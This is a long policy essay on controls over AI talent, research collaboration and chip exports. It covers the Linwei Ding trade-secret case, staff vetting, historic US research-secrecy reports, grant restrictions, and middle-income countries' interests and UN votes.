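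### The engineer who copied Google's files

American supporters of tighter controls often point to Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who came to the United States as a student in 2010 and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors later counted more than 1,000 files.

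At about the same time, a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit Ding as its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either. While he was in China looking for investors, an intern used Ding's badge to make it seem that he was at the office, according to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese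 government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison for the thefts.

The Justice Department has appealed against the acquittal, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up incubator that had invested in it and on three related companies. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

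The case proves that a trusted employee could copy a leading company's AI secrets for about a year, but it is much weaker evidence that China gained anything from them. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Even the judge who upheld the theft convictions called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's pitch to investors also relied partly on tacit knowledge. A Zhisuan document advertised "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform", which he would have had without copying any files.

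The deemed-export rule would not have stopped him either. Ding became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, so by the time of the thefts he was no longer legally a foreign person. The rule would also have missed Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area, some of them about detecting missile launches. Gong was a citizen of both the United States and China, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, and received 46 months in prison. Closer attention to bulk file copying or undeclared second jobs might have caught both men.

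### Vetting people according to their access

That points towards more moderate controls. Just Security argued in July 2026 that AI companies should use technology control plans to manage the risk from foreign staff, rather than ignore the risk or shut those staff out. Defence and chip companies have long used these written procedures to decide who may see controlled technology. BIS expects such a plan to cover physical and computer security, staff screening and training, and regular checks that the plan is working.

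An AI company would have to adapt the usual plan. A defence contractor can log who opened which drawing, but that kind of log would miss controlled information that a model generates and that was never in any file. For example, an employee testing whether an unreleased model will help design a chemical weapon might get an answer that the law controls. Just Security therefore calls for companies to log what employees ask their internal models and what the models return.

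The amount of vetting would depend on how much harm a person's access could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government blacklists.
- People who use unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also face questions about their foreign contacts.
- The few who could copy model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to the government's own security clearance, with continuing checks.

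The companies could not easily do all this themselves. California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, gives job candidates the right to see certain background reports that an employer orders from an outside firm, but investigators do not want to show a suspected spy what they have found. Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive checks and send the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 seems to allow this. It would keep the findings from a suspected spy, but an honest engineer might also lose access because of a mistake she never gets to see.

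The proposal also does less for Chinese nationals than for anyone else, as Just Security concedes. Licence exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers China, so the hardest cases still need individual licences. Under the stricter arms rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Because a company can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under those rules, it may have to keep its Chinese employees out of some weapons-related tests, however well they do in the vetting.

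The Just Security plan covers only foreign staff, but there is no good reason to limit it to them. Ding and Gong would both have been exempt. A company that applied the same levels of vetting and logging to everyone would have had a better chance of noticing them, though it would also have spent more and annoyed more people.

### Is it fair to restrict where people go and work?

The most basic objection is that controls on people, unlike controls on chips, restrict someone's freedom. An engineer who can't leave the country or take a better job loses something important, often without having done anything wrong. International human-rights law recognises a right to leave any country, including one's own. It permits exceptions for national security only if they are necessary and set out in law.

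Supporters can reply that people already accept such limits. Soldiers and intelligence officers give up some freedom to travel and publish, and executives sign non-compete agreements. This is a fair answer where people agreed to the limit in advance and got something in return, as under Taiwanese law, which caps most non-compete agreements at two years and makes employers pay compensation. But it doesn't justify much to someone who joined a private start-up in Hangzhou and later learned that she couldn't travel freely because the state considered her too important.

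The Australian proposal suggests a reasonable test. A government should identify a serious security risk, make the restriction as narrow as it can, and publish the countries and subjects it covers. The US-person rule does fairly well. It is public, applies to one kind of work in one industry, and leaves engineers free to travel and to do almost anything else. An employee who loses access to one project under the deemed-export rule also keeps most of her freedom.

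China's published rule does worse, because it has no time limit and its terms are vague. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would learn how China applied its "wide remit" only from actual cases. The Chinese immigration authority answered in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) that the regulation does not restrict normal travel, which may turn out to be true of Article 4.

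The reported approval requirements seem to fail every part of the test. The list is secret, and it reportedly covers people who have broken no rule. The restrictions on relatives are the hardest to defend. An executive's child knows nothing about training models, so the child is probably kept at home to make sure the parent comes back.

### Is it discrimination?

A different objection to American controls is that they sort employees by nationality. Two engineers with the same job and the same clean record can get different access because one is French and the other Chinese. Many of the people affected left China because they preferred to live elsewhere.

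Defenders of the law usually argue that it reflects what foreign governments do. China recruits scientists abroad and can pressure citizens who have family at home, so an employer can infer something about risk from a Chinese passport even if its holder is loyal. The law also limits the discrimination somewhat, because the deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents and employers generally may not use export controls as an excuse to hire only citizens.

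But citizenship is a crude guide to risk, as the cases of Ding and Gong suggest. Just Security favors having officials look at a person's conduct and contacts instead, as parts of the arms rules already do. Under those rules, the relevant factors are regular travel to certain countries, business or financial ties there, and continuing contact with their agents or nationals.

Screening people for ties to China is better than judging them by passport alone, but it is less neutral than it sounds. An engineer from Chengdu who phones her parents every Sunday and flies home for the new year counts as having continuing contact with Chinese nationals and travelling regularly to China. Her French colleague can call and visit his family just as often without being questioned. A fair reviewer would need to distinguish ordinary family life from signs of a security risk, such as a hidden job or unexplained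 money. That takes time and judgement, and a company with a hundred vacancies may find it easier not to hire Chinese engineers.

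## The case for keeping research and hiring open

If a company finds the checks too much trouble and hires no Chinese engineers, those engineers may work on AI for a competitor instead, perhaps in China. People who favour open research and hiring think this is the usual result of controls on people and ideas. In their view, a country stays ahead by making the next discovery first. That requires good researchers from everywhere, and it requires publishing results early so that other scientists can find mistakes quickly. They also argue that the leading country loses the most by turning people away, because it attracts the most.

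The argument is weak for knowledge that stays dangerous for decades, such as the design of a nuclear weapon, and much stronger for knowledge that soon goes out of date, such as a method of training models that developers will replace within a year or two. Even defenders of openness therefore accept that some research should be restricted, and American advisers and officials have tried several times to define which research that is.

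### The Corson Report

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American universities to improve its weapons. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, sponsored a study by a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The National Academies published the panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson Report.

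The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, much of it directly useful to its armed forces, and that some exchange visitors had intelligence assignments. But when it compared leaks through universities with leaks through other channels, it found a "strong consensus" that universities and open science had contributed very little. More scientific information went to the Soviet Union than came back, but the panel seriously doubted that Soviet forces could get much direct benefit from it soon.

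The panel was more concerned about know-how that visitors gain by working on a research project for a long time. The Bucy Report focused mainly on a similar risk, and Bucy contributed to the panel's work. The panel also expected some university scientists to move into more applied work, which could make campuses more attractive to spies.

Against these risks, the panel set the cost of slower research and fewer well-trained scientists. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", and recommended no restrictions on any university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

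1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

The panel said the government should consider classifying research it paid for if the work would clearly lead to military products in a short time. The panel called other research that met all four conditions a "gray area" and would allow only mild restrictions on it, set out in a written agreement. The government could keep citizens of certain countries off a project it funded, but not out of the university's classrooms or buildings. It could also take 60 days to read a manuscript and ask for changes, but the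 university would keep the right to publish. The panel did not want the government to use export-control law for these cases.

Much of today's AI research meets the first condition, and a training method is arguably a production technique. The fourth condition is harder to meet because most AI methods have a source outside the United States and its allies. Chinese developers release open models only months behind the best American ones and often publish how they built them. A method known only to one or two American companies could still pass the test.

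### Directive 189

President Reagan's administration adopted a simpler rule, with no gray area. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189, says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should classify research when national security requires control.

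Under the directive, a government agency decides before awarding a grant whether to classify the project, and it reviews that decision periodically. If the agency does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it unless a statute provides for the restriction.

This test is easy to apply because a project is either classified or it isn't. It also discourages overclassification, since most universities refuse classified work and an agency that classifies too much will lose the researchers it wants. But it gives officials no milder option when a project is only somewhat risky.

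The exception for statutes could also be large. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a contemporary article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. Congress can pass new restrictions at any time.

The directive is still in force, according to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, and the export regulations' exclusion for fundamental research follows the same idea. But the directive covers only federally funded research, and its definition excludes proprietary work, so it has never protected an AI company's secret training methods.

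### High walls around small fields

The deemed-export rule caused the next big dispute. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended tightening it, partly by considering an employee's country of birth. BIS asked for comments and received 311. It dropped the idea in 2006 and appointed an outside committee to study the whole rule.

*The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), a report by the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it. Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, chaired the committee. Its members included a former deputy director of the CIA and the head of Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, so it was not a lobby for universities.

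Employers were submitting only about 900 applications a year, and three companies accounted for 54 per cent of recent ones. The government had rejected at most nine a year over the previous five years, and only one violation had ever gone to trial. The low rejection rate doesn't prove the rule was useless, because employers may not bother to apply for people they expect the government to refuse, and most approvals came with conditions. But the committee had good reason to suspect that many employers either didn't know about the rule or had found ways around it.

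Its broader argument was that an enemy could get most scientific knowledge from somewhere else, even if American controls worked perfectly. The United States would gain more by helping to create new knowledge than by guarding what it had. The committee wanted "high walls" around "small fields", much like the "small yard, high fence" that Jake Sullivan proposed fifteen years later. It suggested that officials ask seven questions in order:

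1. Is the person's loyalty tied to a country of concern? If so, refuse.
2. Is the information classified? If so, refuse in all but exceptional cases.
3. Is its military use truly significant? If so, refuse.
4. Is the knowledge readily available outside the United States? If so, the person normally needs no licence.
5. Is the work fundamental research? If so, the person needs no licence.
6. Is the employer a "trusted entity", which the government has approved and audits every year? If so, let it decide for itself.
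7. Would refusal do more harm than good? Decide case by case.

Taken literally, the test protects fundamental research only after officials have had three chances to refuse. The committee also wanted officials to consider where a person was born, had lived and had worked, as well as their current citizenship. Its approach was more open than the existing rule about most technology, but in some ways stricter about people.

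The committee rejected relying on classification alone, the approach Directive 189 takes for federally funded research, because classification doesn't account for commercial competition and would keep useful technology off the market. It also rejected relying on visas alone, because the staff who issue them can't be expected to judge fast-moving technology in dozens of fields.

In February 2008 BIS said it had finished reviewing the recommendations and was consulting other agencies, according to Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased*. The same month NFTC (2008), a trade association, and eleven other business groups questioned whether the recommendations were practical. BIS never replaced the old rule with the seven questions.

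### Keeping students out

A government can also keep a foreign researcher off a project by refusing her a visa. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars certain Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research. It applies to people who have studied at, worked for or received funding from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research and industry to strengthen its armed forces.

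The proclamation exempts undergraduates, permanent residents and people whose field would not contribute to that policy. It has no end date. Because it doesn't name the institutions it covers, an applicant may not know that her old university counts against her until a consular officer refuses the visa, and she can't change where she took her first degree.

The United Kingdom's Academic Technology Approval Scheme is based more on the work the applicant will do. Many foreigners who want to do postgraduate study or research in a sensitive subject must get a certificate before they apply for a visa, and officials assess the particular course or project as well as the person. The scheme began in 2007 with subjects related to weapons of mass destruction, and the government later added advanced conventional weapons technology. Citizens of the United States, the European Union and several other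 partners don't need a certificate.

The British scheme is closer to the Corson Report's approach because it starts from a list of subjects. It also partly answers the American committee's objection to relying on visas, since specialists review the project before the visa officer sees the application. But it still uses nationality to decide whom to check.

### Conditions on research grants

Most university scientists need grants, so a funding agency can restrict their work without classifying anything or requiring an export licence. In January 2021, in the last week of his first term, President Trump issued a memorandum called NSPM-33 to protect American research from misappropriation. The Biden administration kept the policy and told agencies to collect more information from universities.

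In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to go much further. The SAFE Research Act would have barred researchers affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" from receiving federal research money until five years after they ended the affiliation. Zhang (2025), in *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties*, reports that researchers who ended it within 90 days of the bill's passage would have been exempt. Applicants would also have had to disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The head of a funding agency could have granted exceptions.

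John Moolenaar, the Republican who wrote the bill, chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that collaborations funded by American taxpayers were strengthening China's armed forces, and cited his committee's investigations of Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners. AAU, an association of research universities, and another university group replied in a joint letter that existing safeguards "are working" and that the bill would duplicate or contradict them. Universities benefit from these partnerships, so their assurance is not independent evidence. But their objection to the bill's breadth was reasonable. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, found that the bill's ban on teaching relationships contradicted exemptions Congress had passed in 2022.

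House and Senate negotiators removed the act from the annual defence bill in December 2025. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) attributes the removal to a campaign that included a letter from more than 750 scholars, though the Senate's version of the bill had never contained the act. According to the American Institute of Physics, the negotiators also cut a House provision to bar the leaders of defence research projects from working with certain foreign institutions for three years.

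They did extend a narrower limit for another year. AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes it as restricting Pentagon research money for anyone who receives support from an institution on the "section 1286 list" of foreign institutions the Pentagon considers a risk to research. The Pentagon can grant waivers. The House passed its next defence bill in July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate was deadlocked over its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

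Funding agencies went ahead on their own. On 8 July 2026, NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* announced a plan that would do part of what the SAFE Research Act had proposed. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) describes the plan as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

Suppose a professor in Ohio has an NSF grant to study machine learning. She could not use the grant to work with anyone employed by the Beijing Institute of Technology, which is on the government's lists. While the grant lasted, she also could not hold a post there or take its money for other research. She and her university would have to certify this when they applied. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warns that a false certification could lead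 to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtain it dishonestly.

The plan is hard to reconcile with Directive 189 because the NSF would restrict how the professor conducts unclassified research. The NSF could reply that it is only choosing what to fund. That distinction is fair if she can find other funding, but many scientists can't.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) notes that Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities, which do much of China's academic AI research, were not on the lists. Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China* cites a report in the journal Science that the plan would stop nearly all collaboration between NSF-funded scientists and China, which therefore seems too strong, at least for AI. A May 2026 proposal from the White House budget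 office would cover these universities too, because it would bar grant-funded research collaboration with whole "countries of concern".

McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, reported on 4 December that the NSF had since dropped some of its most controversial proposals on grants, but that research groups were still pressing it to revise its security policies.

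Universities often cut more ties than the lists require. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that its audits of 30 universities had led to more than 80 actions to end relationships. Some of these actions were "precautionary" and aimed at institutions that were not on the section 1286 list. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduces the results in *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. United Daily News reports that eight of the nine joint American-Chinese institutes investigated by House committees have closed under that scrutiny, including one run by Berkeley and Tsinghua in Shenzhen.

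### Does the old argument fit AI?

The Corson panel was writing about universities, and the most advanced AI research has largely moved out of them. Few universities can afford the thousands of chips needed to train a leading model. The companies that can afford them publish less than academics do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. If the leading companies keep their best methods secret and stay ahead, early publication must matter less to the American lead than defenders of openness suppose.

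AI research may also find military uses much sooner than physics research does. A physicist's discovery might take decades to reach a weapon, but military hackers looking for software flaws could use a better method of training models almost as soon as they read about it. A Chinese professor who sincerely wants to publish everything has little say over how the armed forces use her work. If her university also does military research, an American partner may be helping a weapons programme without knowing it.

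This is a serious challenge, but it supports some restrictions much better than others. If the most valuable secrets are in companies, stopping a professor in Ohio from writing a paper with a colleague in Nanjing does little to protect them. Export law already lets the government control those secrets without restricting universities.

Open hiring also doesn't depend on open publication. A company can recruit from everywhere while keeping its methods secret, and the leading American AI companies do roughly that. The move of research into companies therefore weakens the case for open hiring less than the case for publishing early. An engineer could still take her experience to a rival, which is the reason for vetting people with the most sensitive access.

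The Corson panel had already allowed for the point about military use. Its four conditions would permit restrictions on a method of finding software flaws if China couldn't get it elsewhere and would benefit from it soon, but not on all of machine learning just because one part of it is dangerous.

China's military-civil fusion is a harder objection to answer. The university associations favour the Pentagon's practice of reviewing each project, partly because collaboration lets Americans learn about fields where China is "already leapfrogging the United States". The Corson panel said something similar about Soviet science, and there is much more to learn from Chinese AI research today. But Americans can read Chinese papers and download Chinese models without collaborating. Collaboration is useful mainly for learning what the papers leave out, and the Chinese partners learn the same kind of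 thing from the Americans.

Whether a collaboration is worthwhile therefore depends on who is likely to learn more from it and what they could do with the knowledge. Reviewers can consider these questions for each project, but a ban on a whole country applies regardless of the answers. Project reviews need competent staff, though, and the associations say agencies have been losing the people who do this work.

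### Would it help to act with allies?

A restriction achieves little if the researcher can do the same work in Toronto or Zurich. The Corson panel's fourth condition recognised this by counting friendly countries as a possible source unless their controls are as secure as America's. In 2007 the Deemed Export Advisory Committee found that no other member of the main international export-control groups had a deemed-export rule. Allies relied largely on visas, or didn't regulate such transfers at all. The committee warned that a company with laboratories around the world could move its research out of the United States.

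Some defenders of openness would accept limits only if allies adopted them together. Governments would agree on a short list of research subjects, check people in similar ways, and let researchers move freely among the participating countries. The Australian proposal for controls on talent included special visas to allow this movement. Britain's exemptions already make it somewhat easier, although they are based on citizenship rather than checks on individuals.

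Coordination would make a restriction harder to avoid and less harmful to the first country to adopt it. It could also lengthen the list of restricted subjects, if each government insisted on adding the ones that worried it most. And allies can keep a method from China only if Chinese researchers haven't already worked it out themselves, and in AI they often have.

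## What middle-income countries want from export controls

Even if the United States and its allies agreed on a common set of AI controls, most of the world's governments would have had no say in them. Many of those governments run middle-income countries, which buy AI chips, host data centres and train engineers, but design few of the chips and models that the controls cover. The United States needs their help, because chips that it bars from sale to China can reach China through these countries.

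### Which countries are these?

The World Bank classifies economies every July by national income per person. Until June 2027, lower-middle-income countries are those with between $1,176 and $4,635 per person, and upper-middle-income countries are those with up to $14,375, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *world bank income classification 2026* (2026), a guide for Indian exam candidates. India is in the lower group. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye are in the upper group, which Viet Nam and the Philippines joined this year, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026). Singapore, which comes up in almost every dispute about chips in Southeast Asia, is a high-income country.

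About a hundred countries are middle-income, and they are not a bloc. Malaysia's income per person was more than twice Indonesia's in the 2025 figures BusinessWorld reported. India has nuclear weapons and a huge supply of software engineers, while Malaysia has land and electricity next to Singapore. China is also an upper-middle-income country, though it is the main target of the American controls and runs strict controls of its own.

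American policy also divides middle-income countries. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, as well as Singapore, but it left India off the list. Indian officials therefore have less reason to complain than Malaysian ones, and may even hope to attract some of Malaysia's data centres.

### Four things they want

India and Brazil want chips for their own AI. In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion), partly to give researchers and start-ups access to at least 10,000 AI chips. Under Brazil's national AI plan, presented that July, the government would spend 23 billion reais over four years. The plan includes one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers and language models trained in Portuguese on Brazilian data. Neither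 country makes advanced AI chips, so both plans depend on imports. The amounts are modest by the industry's standards, since Tencent's deal in Japan alone covered more chips than India's minimum target.

Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia want income from hosting data centres. According to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, Malaysia has approved 385.7 billion ringgit (about $95 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, though companies have not yet spent all of it. Thailand offers data-centre investors tax holidays, and Indonesia has set up a special economic zone for digital companies on Batam, an island near Singapore. Thailand, with $9 billion, and Malaysia, with $4 billion, were among the world's top recipients of data-centre investment in the first three quarters of 2025, according to UN figures cited in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast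 Asia’s AI ambitions*.

These governments would like to host both American and Chinese customers. But their data centres need American chips, which limits how far the governments can defy Washington. When BIS issued the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

Most companies in middle-income countries will never train a large model. They want to use somebody else's and be confident it will still work next month. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models gave them a reason to worry. India had already had a smaller scare in July 2025, when Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy's access to its own email and documents after the European Union sanctioned the company. Nayara is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft restored the service within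 days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

Building a national model only partly frees a country from foreign suppliers. The National Law Review reports that more than a third of the "sovereign" AI projects that start from an open model use an American one, and that several others use Alibaba's Qwen. Nobody can switch off a model that a government has already downloaded, so it creates much less dependence than a subscription does. But the next version may not be free, and running any of these models takes chips. Brazil's state technology companies also rely on foreign suppliers for the government cloud they run in Brazil.

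Finally, some of these countries want their students and engineers to be able to study and work abroad. India cares most about this, since its citizens receive the large majority of American H-1B visas. When President Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions in September 2025, India's foreign ministry warned of disruption to families and said the movement of skilled people had helped both economies. The fee is an immigration measure, but India would object in the same way to an export rule that kept Indians out of American laboratories.

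### Which controls hurt whom?

The effects of a control depend on which of these interests a country puts first.

| | Control on chips | Control on access | Control on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for domestic AI | Delays or limits purchases | Little effect on chips the country already owns | Fewer engineers gain experience abroad, but some stay at home |
| Income from hosting | Leaves new data centres without chips | Drives away Chinese tenants | Little effect |
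| Dependable use of foreign models | Little effect while American cloud companies have chips | Can end service overnight | Little effect on customers |
| Mobility | Little direct effect | Can keep foreign staff away from the models they work on | Closes off jobs and courses |

A quota on chip imports hurts the business of hosting foreign tenants more than a national AI programme. If a country may import 50,000 H100s, a public programme of 10,000 chips fits easily within the quota, but a few large data centres for foreign tenants could use all of it. The government would then have to choose between giving chips to local researchers and earning rent from foreign tenants.

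Ordinary users may hardly notice a chip control. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that businesses in the region can still get AI through American cloud companies. He said the controls hurt "the ambition to be the place where the computing sits". Many countries would accept access without hosting, but Malaysia has built its plans around hosting. Brazil might not accept it either, since the point of a national supercomputer is to avoid renting from an American company.

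Access controls can help some people in a host country. If Chinese companies have to leave a data centre in Johor, the operator loses rent, but spare chips might become cheaper for a Malaysian start-up to hire. A control on the model itself is worse for the start-up, which loses its tools and gets nothing in return.

Controls on people set the interests of emigrants against those of their governments. If an American laboratory turns away an engineer from Chennai because of her nationality, she loses a good salary and the chance to learn from the people who build the best models. India may keep an engineer whom it paid to educate. But she may go to London instead, and if she stays in India she needs chips. India would therefore be worst off if one rule kept its engineers at home and another kept chips away from them. At present Indians do better than most under American export law, because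 in 2018 BIS made India eligible for one of its broadest licence exceptions.

### The right to peaceful technology

Diplomats from developing countries who object to export controls often say their countries have a right to the technology. They argue that science is a common inheritance, that rich countries used it freely while developing, and that a state that promises not to build forbidden weapons should be able to buy technology for hospitals, farms and industry like anyone else.

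The model is Article IV of the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It protects members' "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep their promises about weapons. It also commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for those purposes. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states that began with countries refusing to join either side in the Cold War, has complained for decades about "undue restrictions" on such exports. India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and South Africa are members, and Brazil is an observer.

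In 2021 China took up the complaint at the United Nations with a draft resolution co-sponsored by 26 countries, including Cuba, Pakistan and Russia. Its diplomat Geng Shuang argued that states had a right to the peaceful use of emerging technologies. He said governments had set up the export-control regimes with good intentions but often abused them, harming developing countries, according to People's Daily Online (2021), a Chinese state outlet.

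The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) records a version of China's text that is close to Article IV but is broader. The treaty gives its members a right concerning nuclear energy, while China's text gives "all States" an inalienable right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes in general. A state could claim this right without joining any treaty, though the text adds that no one should abuse it in order to spread weapons.

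The resolution discusses nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but not AI. China and its supporters would have to argue that an AI chip is "equipment" for peaceful purposes. That is easy enough when a hospital buys the chip, but much harder when the buyer won't say what it will train. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not legally binding.

Non-alignment is a separate argument, and probably a more important one for many governments. A Malaysian minister can think his country should be free to trade with both China and the United States without holding any theory of rights. China's ambassador Li Song appealed to this view in 2022 when he said, as Xinhua reported, that voting for the resolution did not mean choosing a side. As one of the two sides, China had an interest in saying so. It also imposes the kind of restrictions it complains about, through its own controls on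 rare earths.

Governments also object to others writing the rules. The 2024 resolution calls for "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements", and in July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, asked for AI governance with the United Nations at its centre. The American rule of November 2026 is an example of what they dislike, because BIS put it into effect before inviting comments. Johari, whose country has more at stake than almost any other, told Reuters he was unclear how the rule would affect companies' financing.

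### How middle-income countries voted

The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a new resolution with the same title by 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions. China gained 27 votes because some countries stopped abstaining and others began to take part, while the number of votes against stayed the same.

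A month earlier, members had voted in committee on the whole text and on individual paragraphs. One paragraph expressed concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries.

| | Paragraph on restrictions | Whole resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa, Thailand | For | For |
| Brazil | Abstained | For |
| Mexico, Philippines | Abstained | Abstained |
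| India | Against | Abstained |
| Argentina, Türkiye | Against | Against |

The three Southeast Asian countries that most want to host data centres supported the whole resolution. Brazil liked the principle but would not endorse the complaint. India also voted against a paragraph encouraging further talks on the subject, even though it suffered from technology controls for decades. Its rivalry with China and with Pakistan, one of the sponsors, is probably part of the reason. Another reason may be that India now belongs to several of the groups the resolution criticises.

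### Who belongs to the export-control groups?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the most important of these groups for ordinary dual-use goods. Its 42 members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items, and each government then decides for itself which exports to license. Six members are middle-income countries: Argentina, India, Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye and Ukraine. Brazil, China, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand are not members, though Brazil belongs to the separate groups for nuclear and missile technology.

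Of the six middle-income members of Wassenaar, only South Africa voted for China's resolution in 2024. Argentina, Türkiye and Ukraine voted against it, and India and Mexico abstained. Membership may have influenced these votes, because a government that helps to write a control list may find it harder to call the list unfair. But countries on good terms with the West also found it easier to join, so the votes could reflect those ties instead.

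A seat in the Wassenaar Arrangement would not give Malaysia much influence over AI chips. Members decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block new controls. The United States introduced its AI chip controls outside the group, so even members such as India had no vote on them.

### Does the nuclear bargain fit AI?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only five countries may have nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire them, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for their nuclear material. In return they get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as power reactors and cancer treatment, and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament. They also get some assurance that their neighbours have given up nuclear weapons too.

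Washington asks middle-income countries for much less restraint over AI. Indonesia, for example, may build any model it can, and is only supposed to keep American chips and large amounts of computing power away from Chinese companies.

But Washington also offers much less. When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five newly listed countries, it will consider how well the country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement, according to ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. That gives the government some reason to help but does not assure it of supply. BIS has been clearer about the penalties. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, among other measures.

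The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to a bargain. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, while most other countries faced caps they could raise by reaching an understanding with the American government. All eighteen allies were high-income countries. A middle-income government could at least see what it might gain by negotiating, but it could not have appealed to anyone if BIS had changed the terms, and BIS never enforced the rule.

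Supporters of a right to AI chips also tend to overstate what Article IV gives. Nuclear suppliers don't have to sell all equipment with peaceful uses to every member. They will sell power reactors but have long held back uranium enrichment equipment, because a country can use it to make either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. If AI followed the same pattern, countries might get reliable access to good models and a moderate supply of chips, but not the enormous clusters that can train leading models. Such a right would help a university in São Paulo more than the data centres in Johor.

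Peaceful use is also harder to verify with AI than with nuclear technology. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. Suppliers therefore have a better excuse for not relying on a promise of peaceful use.

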